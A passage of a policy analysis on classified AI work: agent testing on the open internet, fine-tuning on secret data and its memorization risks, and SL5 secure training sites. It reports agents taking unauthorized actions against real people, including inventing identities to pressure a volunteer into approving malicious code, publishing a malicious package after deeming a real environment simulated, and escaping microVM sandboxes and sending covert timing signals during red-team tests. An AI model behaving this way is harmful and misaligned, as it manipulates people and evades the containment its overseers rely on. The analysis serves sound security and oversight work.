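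Tests of how an agent behaves toward real people and organizations are much harder to move into a classified facility. The British institute reported on August 4 that it had deliberately allowed internet access in 122 runs on simulated networks, with the safeguards against cyber misuse switched off. In ten of those runs, models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations, according to the newsletter Last Week in AI. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into approving malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

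An air gap would have protected that volunteer, but it would also have kept testers from seeing the behavior. Testers could build imitation websites and have staff or other models play the people on them. But the model might recognize the imitation, and it might behave differently if it thinks nobody can get hurt. Last Week in AI also describes a review of 141,006 runs. During those runs, Mythos 5 concluded that a real environment was simulated and published a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. Opus 4.7 continued attacking after it recognized that its target was real.

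Agencies can reproduce most tests of a model's attack skills on air-gapped systems, and some tests will be better there because testers can use real secrets. But agencies cannot reproduce the open internet well enough to learn how an agent will act on it. Tests of that behavior rarely need classified material, so the developer or CAISI can run them outside the classified environment, on systems that let the agent reach only approved sites and let staff stop it quickly. Agencies can then reserve the classified system for questions they could not safely investigate elsewhere.

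## Training existing models further on classified data

Fine-tuning a model on a secret report changes the model's weights, and the model may later reproduce part of the report for someone who is not authorized to see it. When a model on a classified network only processes the report to answer a question, its weights do not change, and nothing from the report remains in the model once the agency deletes the conversation.

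Fine-tuning a model on classified text can store secrets in its weights. During training, the model predicts each word of the text, and the software then adjusts the weights to make the correct word more likely. Many of these adjustments teach the model general patterns, such as how an agency lays out its reports. But general patterns don't help it predict an informant's phone number, so it can get better at that only by storing the number itself, a process researchers call memorization.

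Agencies have good reason to fine-tune anyway, because a model that learned from the public internet knows little about specialized intelligence work. In the law journal article *The Collection Fallacy*, Feldman (2026) gives the example of Defense Llama, which is used on classified networks. The contractor Scale AI made it by fine-tuning Meta's Llama model on military doctrine, the laws of war and intelligence community guides. Much of that material is public, so Defense Llama does not show that anyone has trained a commercial model on intelligence reports.

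### The Pentagon's plan

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review, citing a US defense official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing a plan to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Training would take place in a data center accredited for classified projects, where a copy of a company's model would be paired with the data. The Pentagon would own the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearances. According to The Decoder's summary of the article, the Pentagon would first test how well models performed with unclassified data.

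This plan would extend the practice of bringing finished models into government systems, so the company would not need its own SCIF. However, fine-tuning usually takes several attempts, and someone has to read the model's wrong answers to work out which training examples caused them. If company engineers rarely see the data, the Pentagon will need its own machine-learning staff to do this. Otherwise, the engineers will need more frequent access.

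The trial on unclassified data could also measure leakage if staff planted invented secrets in the training set and then tried to get the model to reveal them. Without a test like this, the trial would show only whether fine-tuning makes the model more useful.

There is no public sign that training on classified data has begun. In September, Vincent reported on the Pentagon's move away from Anthropic and its use of "military-tuned" models, but did not mention training on classified data. A company can tune a model for the military without such data, for example by training it to refuse fewer requests.

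Contracts are not much more informative. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents from the Pentagon's 2025 deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each deal was worth up to $200 million and paid for prototypes of military AI tools. Only one of the released contracts covered deployment on classified networks, and many pages were heavily redacted, so the redacted parts could include a clause about training. The plan may also have stalled while the Pentagon replaced Claude, or it may be going ahead in secret.

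### How one compartment's secrets could reach another

The main objection is that a fine-tuned model could undermine the compartment system. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, told German that compartmentalization "goes out the window" if every analyst's AI assistant knows all of an agency's secrets. He gave the example of an Iraq analyst who has no business reading reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology. Raymond now runs a company that sells an alternative to training on secrets, but his concern is reasonable.

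Suppose an agency fine-tunes one model on 40,000 reports about Iraq and 10,000 about China's military. The agency's 200 Iraq analysts and 50 China analysts all use the model, but each team is allowed to see only the reports on its own country. Twenty of the China reports mention one of the agency's Chinese sources, the port manager at a shipping company.

An Iraq analyst is looking into a cargo that arrived late in Basra. The same company shipped it, so she asks the model what it knows about the company. The model might respond in several ways:

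- It names the port manager as an American source. The secret has now reached someone outside the compartment.
- It leaves him out but says that the company's internal shipping records are reliable. She could infer that the agency has a source inside the company.
- It refuses to discuss this company, although it answers questions about every other one. The refusal tells her that there is something to hide.

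The agency's file permissions worked correctly, because she never opened a China report. The question would also look normal to a security officer checking the logs. If she copies the answer into her report, she will probably give it the wrong markings, and the secret will spread to everyone who reads about Iraq. A foreign spy on the Iraq team could do the same thing deliberately.

### How much fine-tuned models memorize

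Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind with classified data, but researchers have run similar tests with private data. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned four small models with roughly one to two billion weights each. The training data included 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing between one and 50 times. The researchers then gave each model the text that came just before an address or number and checked whether the model would produce it.

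Repetition made a large difference. One model, Llama-3.2-1B, revealed 16 percent of the secrets that had appeared five times, 64 percent of those repeated ten times and 95 percent of those repeated 20 times. Another, Gemma-3-1B, revealed almost none at ten repetitions, 8 percent at 20 and 62 percent at 50. The port manager, who is in 20 reports, might therefore be fairly safe with one model but almost certain to be exposed by another.

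As a further check, Noor and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 secrets at different frequencies. The model revealed none of them after one appearance, 36 percent after five and 90 percent after ten. This makes it unlikely that the repeated secrets in the main experiment happened to be easier to remember.

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) reports a much weaker link between repetition and memorization. The researchers fine-tuned models on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries to write follow-up plans for patients. In one model, the number of times a name appeared in the records explained less than 24 percent of the variation in how often the researchers could extract it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorized them only when the researchers made each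 adjustment to the weights about ten times larger.

The two results probably differ because the tasks were different. Noor and colleagues trained their models to write out private details, while a follow-up plan does not need anyone's name. A model that summarizes intelligence reports would often have to write names, so it would be closer to the models Noor and colleagues trained.

Larger models gave inconsistent results in the hospital study. Szep and colleagues counted how many different names from the records appeared in each model's output. Fine-tuning raised the count from 558 to 1,236 for a Llama model with three billion weights, but lowered it from 1,002 to 310 for one with eight billion. The original models had not been trained on the records, so many of the matches must have been common names. These models are all far smaller than frontier models, and earlier research found that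 memorization tends to increase with model size.

LoRA, the most common lighter method of fine-tuning, trains only a small add-on called an adapter. It may reduce leakage when secrets appear rarely in the data and training is short, but an agency should not rely on it to separate compartments. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) reports that LoRA brought copying of the training data close to zero in GPT-2 and Llama 3 models. But Noor and colleagues also used LoRA, and their models still leaked most of the frequently repeated secrets. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports that LoRA did not prevent memorization in a test with names and ID numbers, in which the models went through the data 20 times.

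### Separate models, or files instead of training

The simplest way to protect compartments is to train a separate model for each one. In the example, the Iraq team would use a model trained only on Iraq reports, which could not reveal the port manager because he was not in its training data.

Adapters let every team share the same base model, which saves computing resources. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes a system called LOCKET that keeps a separate adapter for each level of access and uses a digital key to choose one for each request. The approach is as secure as the software that chooses the adapter, and that software is much easier to test than what a model has memorized.

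The number of adapters could grow quickly. An agency with ten compartments has 1,023 possible combinations of access, although its staff would hold far fewer in practice. *Permit* (2026) warns that separate modules create substantial extra work as roles and permission levels multiply, and *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) adds that combining modules complicates the serving system.

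If the system used one adapter at a time, an analyst with access to both compartments could ask about Iraq and then about China, but neither version of the model would have learned both sets of facts. The model would therefore be less useful for finding connections between the compartments, which is often why agencies give someone access to both.

Retrieval avoids most of these problems because the agency's search system gives the model only reports that the user may read. The Iraq analyst's question would never bring up a China report, while a colleague cleared for both could get passages from both in one answer. The agency can change someone's access immediately, without retraining the model.

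The search index needs the same protection as the reports, because it contains a mathematical form of their contents. The system can also miss a relevant report, and the model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Retrieval is good at supplying facts but may not teach the model a new skill, such as interpreting an unusual kind of radar data. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, described the dilemma to German as "kind of a Catch-22", because a model trained on enough classified data to be useful may retain too much of it.

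An agency could avoid much of that dilemma by fine-tuning the model only to teach it skills, using material that all its users may read, such as training manuals, report formats and invented examples. It could use retrieval for everything else. If a skill depends on data from one compartment, the agency could train an adapter for that compartment alone. An adapter would be harder to justify for a large archive of ordinary reports, which an analyst can already search.

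### Filters and privacy-preserving training

Another option is to let the model learn everything and check its answers before users see them. A filter could block the port manager's name, but it would need a list of secrets to look for, and that list would be among the most sensitive files in the agency. The filter would also have trouble catching the second answer in the example, which contains no secret name but still suggests that the agency has a source.

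Training the model to respect each user's permissions is no more reliable. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) warns that models may appear to follow access rules but then fail on real data or detailed policies.

A model can also refuse to reveal a secret that it still contains. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, which normally refuse to recite long passages from copyrighted books. The researchers used only novels by Haruki Murakami to fine-tune the models to expand plot summaries into full text. The models then reproduced passages by more than 30 other authors, some over 460 words long. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had reproduced no more than 26 words in a row.

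The models had memorized those books during their original training, and the later fine-tuning caused them to reproduce the text. Similarly, an agency that trained its model not to discuss the port manager might undo that training the next time it fine-tuned the model for a harmless task. The risk is probably lower for a report that appeared a few times in the training data than for a famous novel that appears in many places online.

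Privacy-preserving training tries to stop the model from memorizing secrets in the first place. The standard method, differential privacy, works out how much each training record would change the weights, limits that change and adds random noise to the total. Noor and colleagues made 9,600 attempts to extract a secret from models trained this way, and none succeeded. But the models became much worse at a standard test in which they had to judge whether one sentence follows from another:

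| Model | Secrets revealed after 10 repetitions, ordinary fine-tuning | Test accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Test accuracy, differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 64% | 79% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 88% | 87% | 74% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Almost none | 75% | 58% |
| VaultGemma-1B | Almost none | 54% | 32% |

The test has three possible answers, so VaultGemma's 32 percent is no better than guessing. Limiting each record's influence without adding noise preserved accuracy but did not reliably prevent leaks. It delayed leaks from Llama, but Llama still leaked every secret that had appeared 50 times. It made Gemma-3 leak more at that frequency.

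Differential privacy also offers a mathematical guarantee, but it is of limited use for intelligence reports. A setting called epsilon controls the strength of the guarantee. If epsilon is 5, as in the main experiment, one record can multiply the probability of any particular output by at most about e⁵, or 148, apart from a very small allowance for failure. The guarantee weakens when a secret appears in several records. For the port manager's 20 reports, the limit would be about e¹⁰⁰, which is no protection. The models did much better than this, but only against the attacks that the researchers tried.

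Szep and colleagues found that differential privacy reduced one measure of leakage from the discharge summaries by more than 60 percent, the best result of any method they tried, but that training was unstable. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) reports no successful extraction from a small model trained with differential privacy. After ordinary fine-tuning, however, a model could reveal a secret when given a special trigger but not when given the text that preceded the secret in training. An agency that tested the model with only the preceding text would wrongly conclude that the secret was safe.

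Differential privacy is therefore most suitable for teaching a model patterns that many records share, and much less suitable when an agency wants the model to retain particular facts.

### Whether the tuned weights are classified

No public rule appears to establish whether fine-tuning a model on classified data makes its weights classified. The natural place to settle this is a security classification guide, in which officials list what information about a program is classified and at what level. DOD's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) governs how the department produces these guides.

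Some writers think it obvious that a model trained on classified data is itself classified. Everforth ECS's *Securing Sensitive AI*, a government contractor's blog post, says that models trained on sensitive data "inherit the same classification". A blog post at Canisius, a university in New York State, concludes that a Secret-level model found to contain Top Secret information would itself be Top Secret, and that staff would have to take it offline and start wiping the machine.

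Neither post has legal authority, but officials would probably reach the same conclusion. Anyone who restates classified information must carry its markings over, and the experiments show that fine-tuned weights can contain exact pieces of the training data. Until someone can prove that a set of weights contains no secrets, the safe rule is to give it the highest classification and all the compartments of the data it was trained on. In the example, only people cleared for both the Iraq and China data could use the shared model, which would defeat much of its purpose.

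The same rule would prevent the developer from getting its improved model back. Staff cannot review a trillion weights the way they review a document before moving it to a less secret network. Ownership of the data would not settle who owned the tuned weights, because these would combine the company's model with the government's secrets.

The developer could still benefit from what people learned in the process. For example, if the agency finds that the model misreads a common military date format and officials approve the finding for release, the developer can invent examples and train its next ordinary model on them. Anthropic's nuclear classifier came from a similar exchange.

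An adapter generally works only with the base model it was trained for, so each time the developer releases a better model, the agency has to bring it in, fine-tune it and repeat the tests. The fine-tuning may be quick, since it took less than a day for the trillion-weight model in the earlier example, but the tests and approvals could take months. In the meantime, analysts might have to choose between an old model fine-tuned for their work and a newer one that reasons better.

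Fine-tuning also makes it harder to change suppliers. If the Pentagon had trained Claude on classified reports, it would have had to repeat that training on ChatGPT or Grok when it dropped Anthropic. A library of reports can work with any model. Agencies that fine-tune should keep the training data and the software they used so they can start again with another company's model. *Title 50 War and National Defense*, part of the US Code, calls for guidance to intelligence agencies on modifying models that others have trained, and for guidelines on tracking how retraining or retiring a model affects connected systems.

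The Intelligence Community's 2024 interim guidance allows agencies to fine-tune commercial models, but they must follow their existing privacy rules on searching, keeping and sharing any covered information they use, such as information about Americans. Feldman argues that these rules make no sense for model weights, because nobody can look up or delete one person's record in them. Cautious agencies may therefore avoid fine-tuning and depend on commercial models they cannot inspect. Feldman proposes exempting models with verifiable privacy protections.

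Feldman is right that the rules were written for databases, but seems too optimistic in calling memorization "increasingly manageable", given the accuracy that Noor and colleagues' models lost. An exemption would need to specify which attacks a model must withstand and how often the agency must repeat the tests. The intelligence community promised to review its guidance every six months but had not published a revision by the time Feldman's article appeared.

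Suppose the agency in the example has to remove one of the 50,000 reports. Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that train a model to forget chosen text, and Szep and colleagues found that one of them gave fairly consistent results. But the model may still contain the text even if it no longer produces it, as with the copyrighted books. The reliable method is to go back to the original weights and repeat the fine-tuning without the report. If the agency used adapters, it would need to replace only those trained on the report, provided it had recorded which reports went into each one.

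## Running frontier training in facilities built to classified standards

Fine-tuning a model on secrets takes tens or hundreds of chips, but training a new frontier model takes a campus full of them. The most demanding of the four views is that developers should build that campus to standards derived from SCIFs, so that foreign intelligence services could not steal the model. This might add 7 to 10 percent to the price of a site, which a large developer could probably afford. The developer would have much more trouble getting suitable chips, vetting its researchers and keeping work moving on a network with no outside connections.

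### RAND's five levels and the SL5 draft

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND defined five security levels by the strongest attackers a developer could probably stop at each one:

| Level | Attackers | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
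| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that started work in March 2025, is trying to turn the top security level into instructions that builders and engineers can follow. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out a preliminary version in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They thank OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, among others, but caution that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

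The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings, new chip features and a program for vetting staff. Chip features, for example, have to be designed before the chip goes into production. The task force wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029, but it isn't asking anyone to train models this way today. It wants a developer that has prepared for SL5 to be able to switch within six months of deciding to.

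Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's standard catalog of security controls. Many controls in the catalog contain blanks for each organization to fill in. One control requires entry vestibules with interlocking doors but leaves their locations blank, and the draft specifies every entrance and exit of the secure area. The complete standard will build on the Defense Department's IL6 requirements, but the task force has not yet worked out how the two fit together.

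### How an SL5 training site would work

Every computer or terminal that can reach protected information would have to be in a Red Zone, a space built to a subset of the ICD 705 rules. Areas with no network path to that information are Black Zones, and one building can contain both. How much of ICD 705 applies depends on which threats the developer wants to guard against. Soundproofing does little to prevent the theft of weights, because a terabyte of data is too much to convey in speech, but it matters if the developer also wants to protect its research ideas.

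The SL5 Network links the Red Zones and connects to nothing else. It could join a data center to an office in San Francisco if the developer built both to the standard. Each link between sites would pass through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the traffic.

The most sensitive computers would sit in Weight Enclaves, isolated sections of the network that hold the weights of "covered models". These are the models a developer has decided need SL5 protection. All training, inference and fine-tuning of a covered model would happen in an enclave, as would research on its internal workings. Only tested and cryptographically signed code could run there, and nobody could write code interactively. Researchers could try out unreviewed code elsewhere on the SL5 Network, in confined machines that cannot reach the weights.

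Hardware would also limit how fast data could leave an enclave, even if an attacker had defeated every other protection. Thiergart and colleagues do not set a speed. At 100 kilobits per second, for example, the trillion-weight model used in earlier examples, which fills a terabyte, would take about two and a half years to leak out. A thief who compressed the weights to half their size would still need 15 months.

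The same link could carry about 3,000 tokens of text per second. That would be enough for roughly 100 people to read the model's answers at once, but far too little for thousands of AI agents. The draft suggests saving bandwidth by removing the model's reasoning before sending out an answer, or by having the model write short plans for weaker models outside the enclave to carry out. The method works only if the weights are much larger than the output that people need.

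Each enclave would have to stay in a single facility, and developers could not connect enclaves over a network. To train one model at two sites, a developer would have to carry encrypted disks between them. The draft mentions daily exchanges of training updates as a speculative possibility, but says this rule could make training across several sites infeasible.

Enclave computers would also need shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. The racks would supplement the shielding in the walls, partly because an advanced model might learn to send covert messages by varying the signals its hardware gives off.

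Attackers could also plant material in the training data to corrupt a model. A developer would therefore hold all outside data in a separate staging area, scan it for such material, and have people review what the scanner flagged. Suppose the 20 trillion tokens in the earlier training example came from 20 billion documents, and the scanner flagged one in 10,000. At a minute each, those two million documents would take one full-time reviewer about 17 years. The draft allows reviewers to check a sample instead. According to the draft, no existing scanner is good enough to stop a sophisticated attacker.

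### A building like a SCIF, without accreditation

A developer could follow every line of the SL5 draft and still not be allowed to keep a single Secret document in the building. For that it would need a company clearance, a sponsor and separate government approvals for the space and the computers. The draft borrows the construction rules and replaces the government's part in them:

| | Accredited SCIF | Red Zone under the SL5 draft |
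|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Sensitive compartmented information | Model weights and other company secrets |
| Who approves it | A government accrediting official | The company's own chief security officer or site security manager |
| Whether it needs a sponsor | Yes | No |
| Who can enter without an escort | People with the right clearance and briefing | People the company has vetted to its highest level |
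| Encrypted lines to other buildings | Encryption is enough | Enclave traffic also needs alarmed or hardened conduits |

Self-certification would save a lot of time because the developer would not have to wait for a sponsor or inspector. However, the person signing the approval would work for a company that loses money every day the site stands idle. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of private certification as an open question. An outside assessor, like the one Mitch and colleagues proposed for government suppliers, would make the approval more credible without requiring full accreditation.

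If an agency later wanted to use the site for classified work, the developer could have to make expensive changes, as could a company that builds a SCIF before it has a sponsor. A developer that expects such work should find a sponsor early and seek accreditation for only one room or hall. If it got the whole site accredited for SCI, its uncleared researchers would lose unrestricted access to the training cluster.

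### The cost of one large site

The draft contains no cost estimate, but earlier figures allow a rough one. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, is a reasonable example of a 2026 training site. Crusoe, its developer, announced in March 2025 that the campus would have eight buildings, about four million square feet and 1.2 gigawatts of power.

| Item | Basis | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Two kilowatts each, including cooling | 600,000 |
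| Whole site, including chips | Amazon's planned $38 million per megawatt | $46 billion |
| Secure construction | $600 to $1,000 extra per square foot | $2.4 billion to $4 billion |
| Shielded racks | About 8,300 racks at an assumed $100,000 each | $0.8 billion |
| Total security premium | | $3.2 billion to $4.8 billion |

The construction figures come from the Army Corps of Engineers' tool. They are adjusted for inflation and include radio shielding, and the higher one also includes security labor during the project. Both figures warrant caution because the Corps designed that part of the tool for SCIFs of up to 5,000 square feet, and this campus is 800 times that size.

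Office SCIF prices could easily be too high for a data hall. Large rooms cost less per square foot, a hall needs few interior walls, and most of the space on a campus might not need to be a Red Zone. But office prices could also be too low. An office SCIF has a few ducts and cables crossing its perimeter, while a data hall needs large coolant pipes and enough electrical cable to supply a small town. Builders would have to filter or isolate each pipe and cable so that it didn't carry signals out. A rack that draws 120 kilowatts also has to get rid of its heat through a sealed metal enclosure. These costs depend on power and the number of racks, which a price per square foot doesn't reflect.

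Even if the true premium were twice as high, it would be around a fifth of the cost of the site. Delay could cost about as much as the secure construction. If computers account for $30 billion of the total and lose their value over five years, every month they sit idle costs $500 million. A seven-month wait for a final inspection, the longest that Bryan Construction reported for the Defense Intelligence Agency, would cost $3.5 billion. The developer could avoid some of this by installing the chips later, but it would then be training on fewer chips than its competitors.

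A developer could also secure only one of the eight buildings. On the same assumptions, this would add $300 million to $500 million to construction costs, and the building would hold about 75,000 chips. At the chip speed assumed earlier, those chips could train the trillion-weight model in under three weeks. A new frontier model might need far more computing, but one secure building would still be useful for a developer's most sensitive training.

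Existing classified clouds are a poor substitute. The $800 million that the administration was redirecting to chips for the intelligence agencies would buy around 10,000 chips, less than 2 percent of the number at the example site. Training the trillion-weight model on them would take about four and a half months, during which no analyst could use them. Even the full $9 billion request would buy only a fifth as many chips as the site has. Amazon's planned 1.3 gigawatts of capacity for government customers would be about the size of one such campus, but some of it is for unclassified work.

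### Chips, old buildings and repairs

Chips that meet the SL5 draft's requirements may not be ready by 2028. A chip has to decrypt data before it can compute with it, so an attacker who controls the server around it might be able to read the model weights. The draft calls for chips that can block the server from accessing their memory, encrypt everything they send to each other, prove what software they are running and resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the server's main processor for memory isolation and for checking code. Chipmakers also tend not to design against physical attacks.

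Signed code does not fully solve the problem, because an attacker could run approved operations in an order that leaks data. Thiergart and colleagues describe two possible defenses. The chip could check that operations run in an approved sequence, or engineers could combine operations into larger blocks and verify that each block is safe. The second approach does not need the chipmaker's help, but it makes the developer's software more complicated.

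Developers need to ask for these features before a chipmaker finishes a design, and the features take years to develop. A developer that first asked in 2028 would probably have to wait for a later generation of chips. One developer may also have too little influence to change a product that Nvidia sells to everyone, so several would do better to agree on the same requirements.

Converting an existing site would be harder than building a new one. Builders would have to add continuous shielding to halls already full of pipes and cables, and the developer would probably have to shut down each hall during the work. According to the draft, developers cannot add these protections at short notice. But a developer could leave room for shielding and plan the cable routes in a building it is designing now, at much lower cost.

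Repairs look more manageable. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported that a training run on about 16,000 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly because of hardware. At the same rate, 600,000 chips would have nearly 300 a day, though many would need only a restart. If a fifth of the interruptions needed an hour's work in the hall, repairs would take about 115 hours of staff time a day, because the draft requires two authorized people in a Red Zone at all times. That is roughly 14 people working eight-hour shifts, which a company with a $46 billion site can afford.

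Unusual faults would cause more trouble. A specialist from the chipmaker would need a constant escort and could not connect a laptop to the chipmaker's network for help. The developer might also have to destroy some faulty parts instead of returning them, which would make it harder for the manufacturer to find the cause.

### Researchers, code and customers

Each job at the developer would have one of five sensitivity levels. Everyone would fill in a private version of the SF-86, the government's questionnaire for security clearances, and people at the top two levels would also have interviews and reference checks. The developer would repeat the screening every 13 to 18 months. But a company can use only sources legally open to it, and has no access to intelligence files that might show whether a foreign service had approached an applicant. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting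 is enough against the attackers they describe, and think developers may need government help or new laws.

Foreign researchers would have a better chance of working in such a facility than in an accredited SCIF, because a private standard does not have to exclude them. However, the draft lists the screening of non-US citizens as an open question. An American company would find it difficult to investigate someone's life in China, and doing so could put their relatives there at risk. If developers responded by excluding Chinese-born researchers, they would lose a large share of the best people in the field. Privacy law could also restrict close monitoring of staff. The draft questions whether such monitoring is feasible in California, where many developers are based.

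The rules on who can enter a Red Zone create a problem that may be unintended. Every terminal on the SL5 Network has to be in a Red Zone, and only people vetted to the highest level can enter without a constant escort. That level is meant for the few people who look after the weights. Suppose 300 researchers use the network and 40 of them are vetted to the highest level. If each of the 40 could escort ten people, 26 of them would have to spend their working day escorting the other 260. The developer could instead vet all 300 to the highest level, but then the trusted group would no longer be small. A later version of the rules will probably need to let researchers use the network unescorted without giving them access to the weights.

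Daily work would also slow down. Engineers often change code during a training run because something has crashed or the model has stopped improving. In an enclave, they would have to write the fix elsewhere, test it, get it signed and then transfer it. An extra hour with the whole site idle would waste almost $700,000 of computing. Automated tests and AI reviewers could shorten the wait, but an attacker might try to fool the reviewers.

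The SL5 Network has no outside connections, so public customers could not use a covered model through it. The developer could sell a weaker model and keep the best one for itself, or copy the best model's weights to an ordinary data center when it was ready to sell access. The copy would then have only that data center's protection. The draft assumes that this conflict between security and sales will become less important. Its main use case is a company where AI does nearly all the research, which makes the model worth more inside the company than as a product. That may happen, but until then, a developer that pays for its chips with customer revenue would find it hard to keep its best model off the market.

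### Whether SL5 would stop training

If the government required SL5 for all frontier training tomorrow, it could halt that training for months or even years. The necessary chips do not exist, the vetting system is untested, and developers could not quickly convert their existing buildings. A rival country without such a rule would keep training. This is a convincing argument against an immediate mandate, but a weaker one against the task force's proposal to prepare now and decide later.

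Nevo's answer, described earlier, is that only the most sensitive work has to move, because most people at a lab don't need to read the full weights. Most of the staff could probably stay where they are, but the largest cluster would have to move, because training constantly changes the weights and therefore has to take place inside an enclave.

A developer could reduce the burden by training only some of its models in a secure facility. It might train its ordinary products at normal sites and use one secure building for a model designed to automate AI research. But if that model were built from one trained at a normal site, a spy could steal the earlier version or tamper with it before the transfer. The developer would therefore have to decide early in a model's development whether it was likely to become dangerous or valuable enough to need the secure building.

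Research ideas are even harder to confine. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND report that Nevo co-wrote, points out that weights can stay on a few guarded servers, whereas ideas spread through code, documents, conversations and people's memories. It cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A spy who learned a year's worth of improvements might therefore need only around a third as much computing to match a given model.

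The RAND researchers identified 44 ways to steal such ideas, and the experts they consulted thought human spying was highly feasible even for weak attackers. An employee might also say too much at a conference. Protection at the top two levels could require isolated facilities, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. The researchers expect these measures to disrupt daily work more than protecting weights would.

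This weakens Nevo's answer for a developer that wants to protect its methods as well as its models. However, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a developer could reasonably protect its weights strongly and its ideas much more lightly. That seems the most practical choice for now, because a rival can use a stolen model immediately but still needs chips, data and skilled staff to use a stolen method.

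### What OpenAI's offline training shows

OpenAI has already taken one step that once looked difficult by cutting live internet access from its frontier training. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI model got online during a training run through a badly configured DNS server, part of the system that turns web names into network addresses. OpenAI paused its top training work for 11 days. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the company's most advanced models now search a saved copy of the web during training.

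OpenAI then set teams of its strongest models to attack the new arrangement, using hundreds of billions of tokens. Some agents combined several software flaws to escape from their microVMs, the small virtual machines meant to contain them. Others sent signals between supposedly separate machines by varying the timing of shared hardware. OpenAI sent fixes to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, and began monitoring for the hidden signals. It said the agents found no easy way out that its monitors would miss, but it expects future models to find flaws it doesn't know about.

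OpenAI says it will keep models off the live web during this training until it has better safeguards. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, also describes containing models in sandboxed environments during research, and testing and closely monitoring the models its own staff use.

OpenAI's experience is good evidence that a leading developer can train frontier models without the live web, and can make the change without a months-long pause. It also makes the draft's staging area for outside data seem more realistic, because staff can scan a saved copy of the web before a model reads it. Anthropic has made a similar change for its internal evaluations.

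OpenAI has not built an air-gapped site. According to Constantin, the company cannot yet cut every connection because its staff rely on a few to run and monitor tests. OpenAI was also mainly trying to contain its models, whereas SL5 is mainly meant to keep out spies. A saved copy of the web does not protect against a bribed employee, a tampered chip or someone listening for radio signals. The SL5 draft treats a misbehaving model as a kind of insider threat but does not yet include specific measures against one.

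The hidden timing signals also support the draft's preference for physical separation. Software may not be enough to isolate two jobs that share a processor, and a foreign agency could look for the same weakness. However, OpenAI's tests show how heavily developers now use agents. At the example limit of 100 kilobits per second, 100 billion tokens would take about a year to leave an enclave. A developer would have to keep most of that text inside or set a much higher limit, which would let a thief take the weights sooner.

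### NIST's lighter draft

The government has begun with a less ambitious document, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft published for public comment in July 2026 on behalf of NIST and CAISI. Private companies can follow it voluntarily, and it does not apply to national security systems unless the responsible officials approve.

Guo and Tomlinson adapt NIST's earlier work on scientific supercomputers. They divide a data center's computing environment into four zones, for computing, data storage, management and outside access, and examine the threats to each. For example, an attacker might take over the small controller that lets administrators restart a server remotely, or alter the software that runs when a server starts up. Checking for these threats is useful at any training site, and most developers could start without relocating staff or doing construction.

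The NIST draft differs most from SL5 in assuming a connected data center. Its access zone links the site to outside networks, and its storage systems may bring in outside data and share models with other organizations. This design suits a company that trains models and sells access to them from the same infrastructure, but it would not be enough to stop a top-priority operation by a foreign state.

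The NIST draft also leaves out the building, the site perimeter, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff. NIST plans to cover these in a related project. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes the draft as carrying out the Trump administration's call for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers, but NIST describes it as groundwork for future guidelines.

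Other standards do little to fill the gap in physical security. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing data center standards rarely include adequate protection against signal leakage unless the site is classified. It recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and recording where AI chips and their networks need different controls. This is the same basic method used for SL5, but with a much lower starting point.

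A standard for SL3 may soon give developers an intermediate option. NIST (2026) scheduled talks on the SL5 overlay, a RAND standard for SL3 and a CAISI framework in one session of a July workshop on AI data center security. SL3 is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, so it would leave a developer exposed to determined state agencies. But a developer could work toward SL3 at its existing sites while designing its next site with space for shielding, separate cable routes and a hall it could cut off from every outside network.
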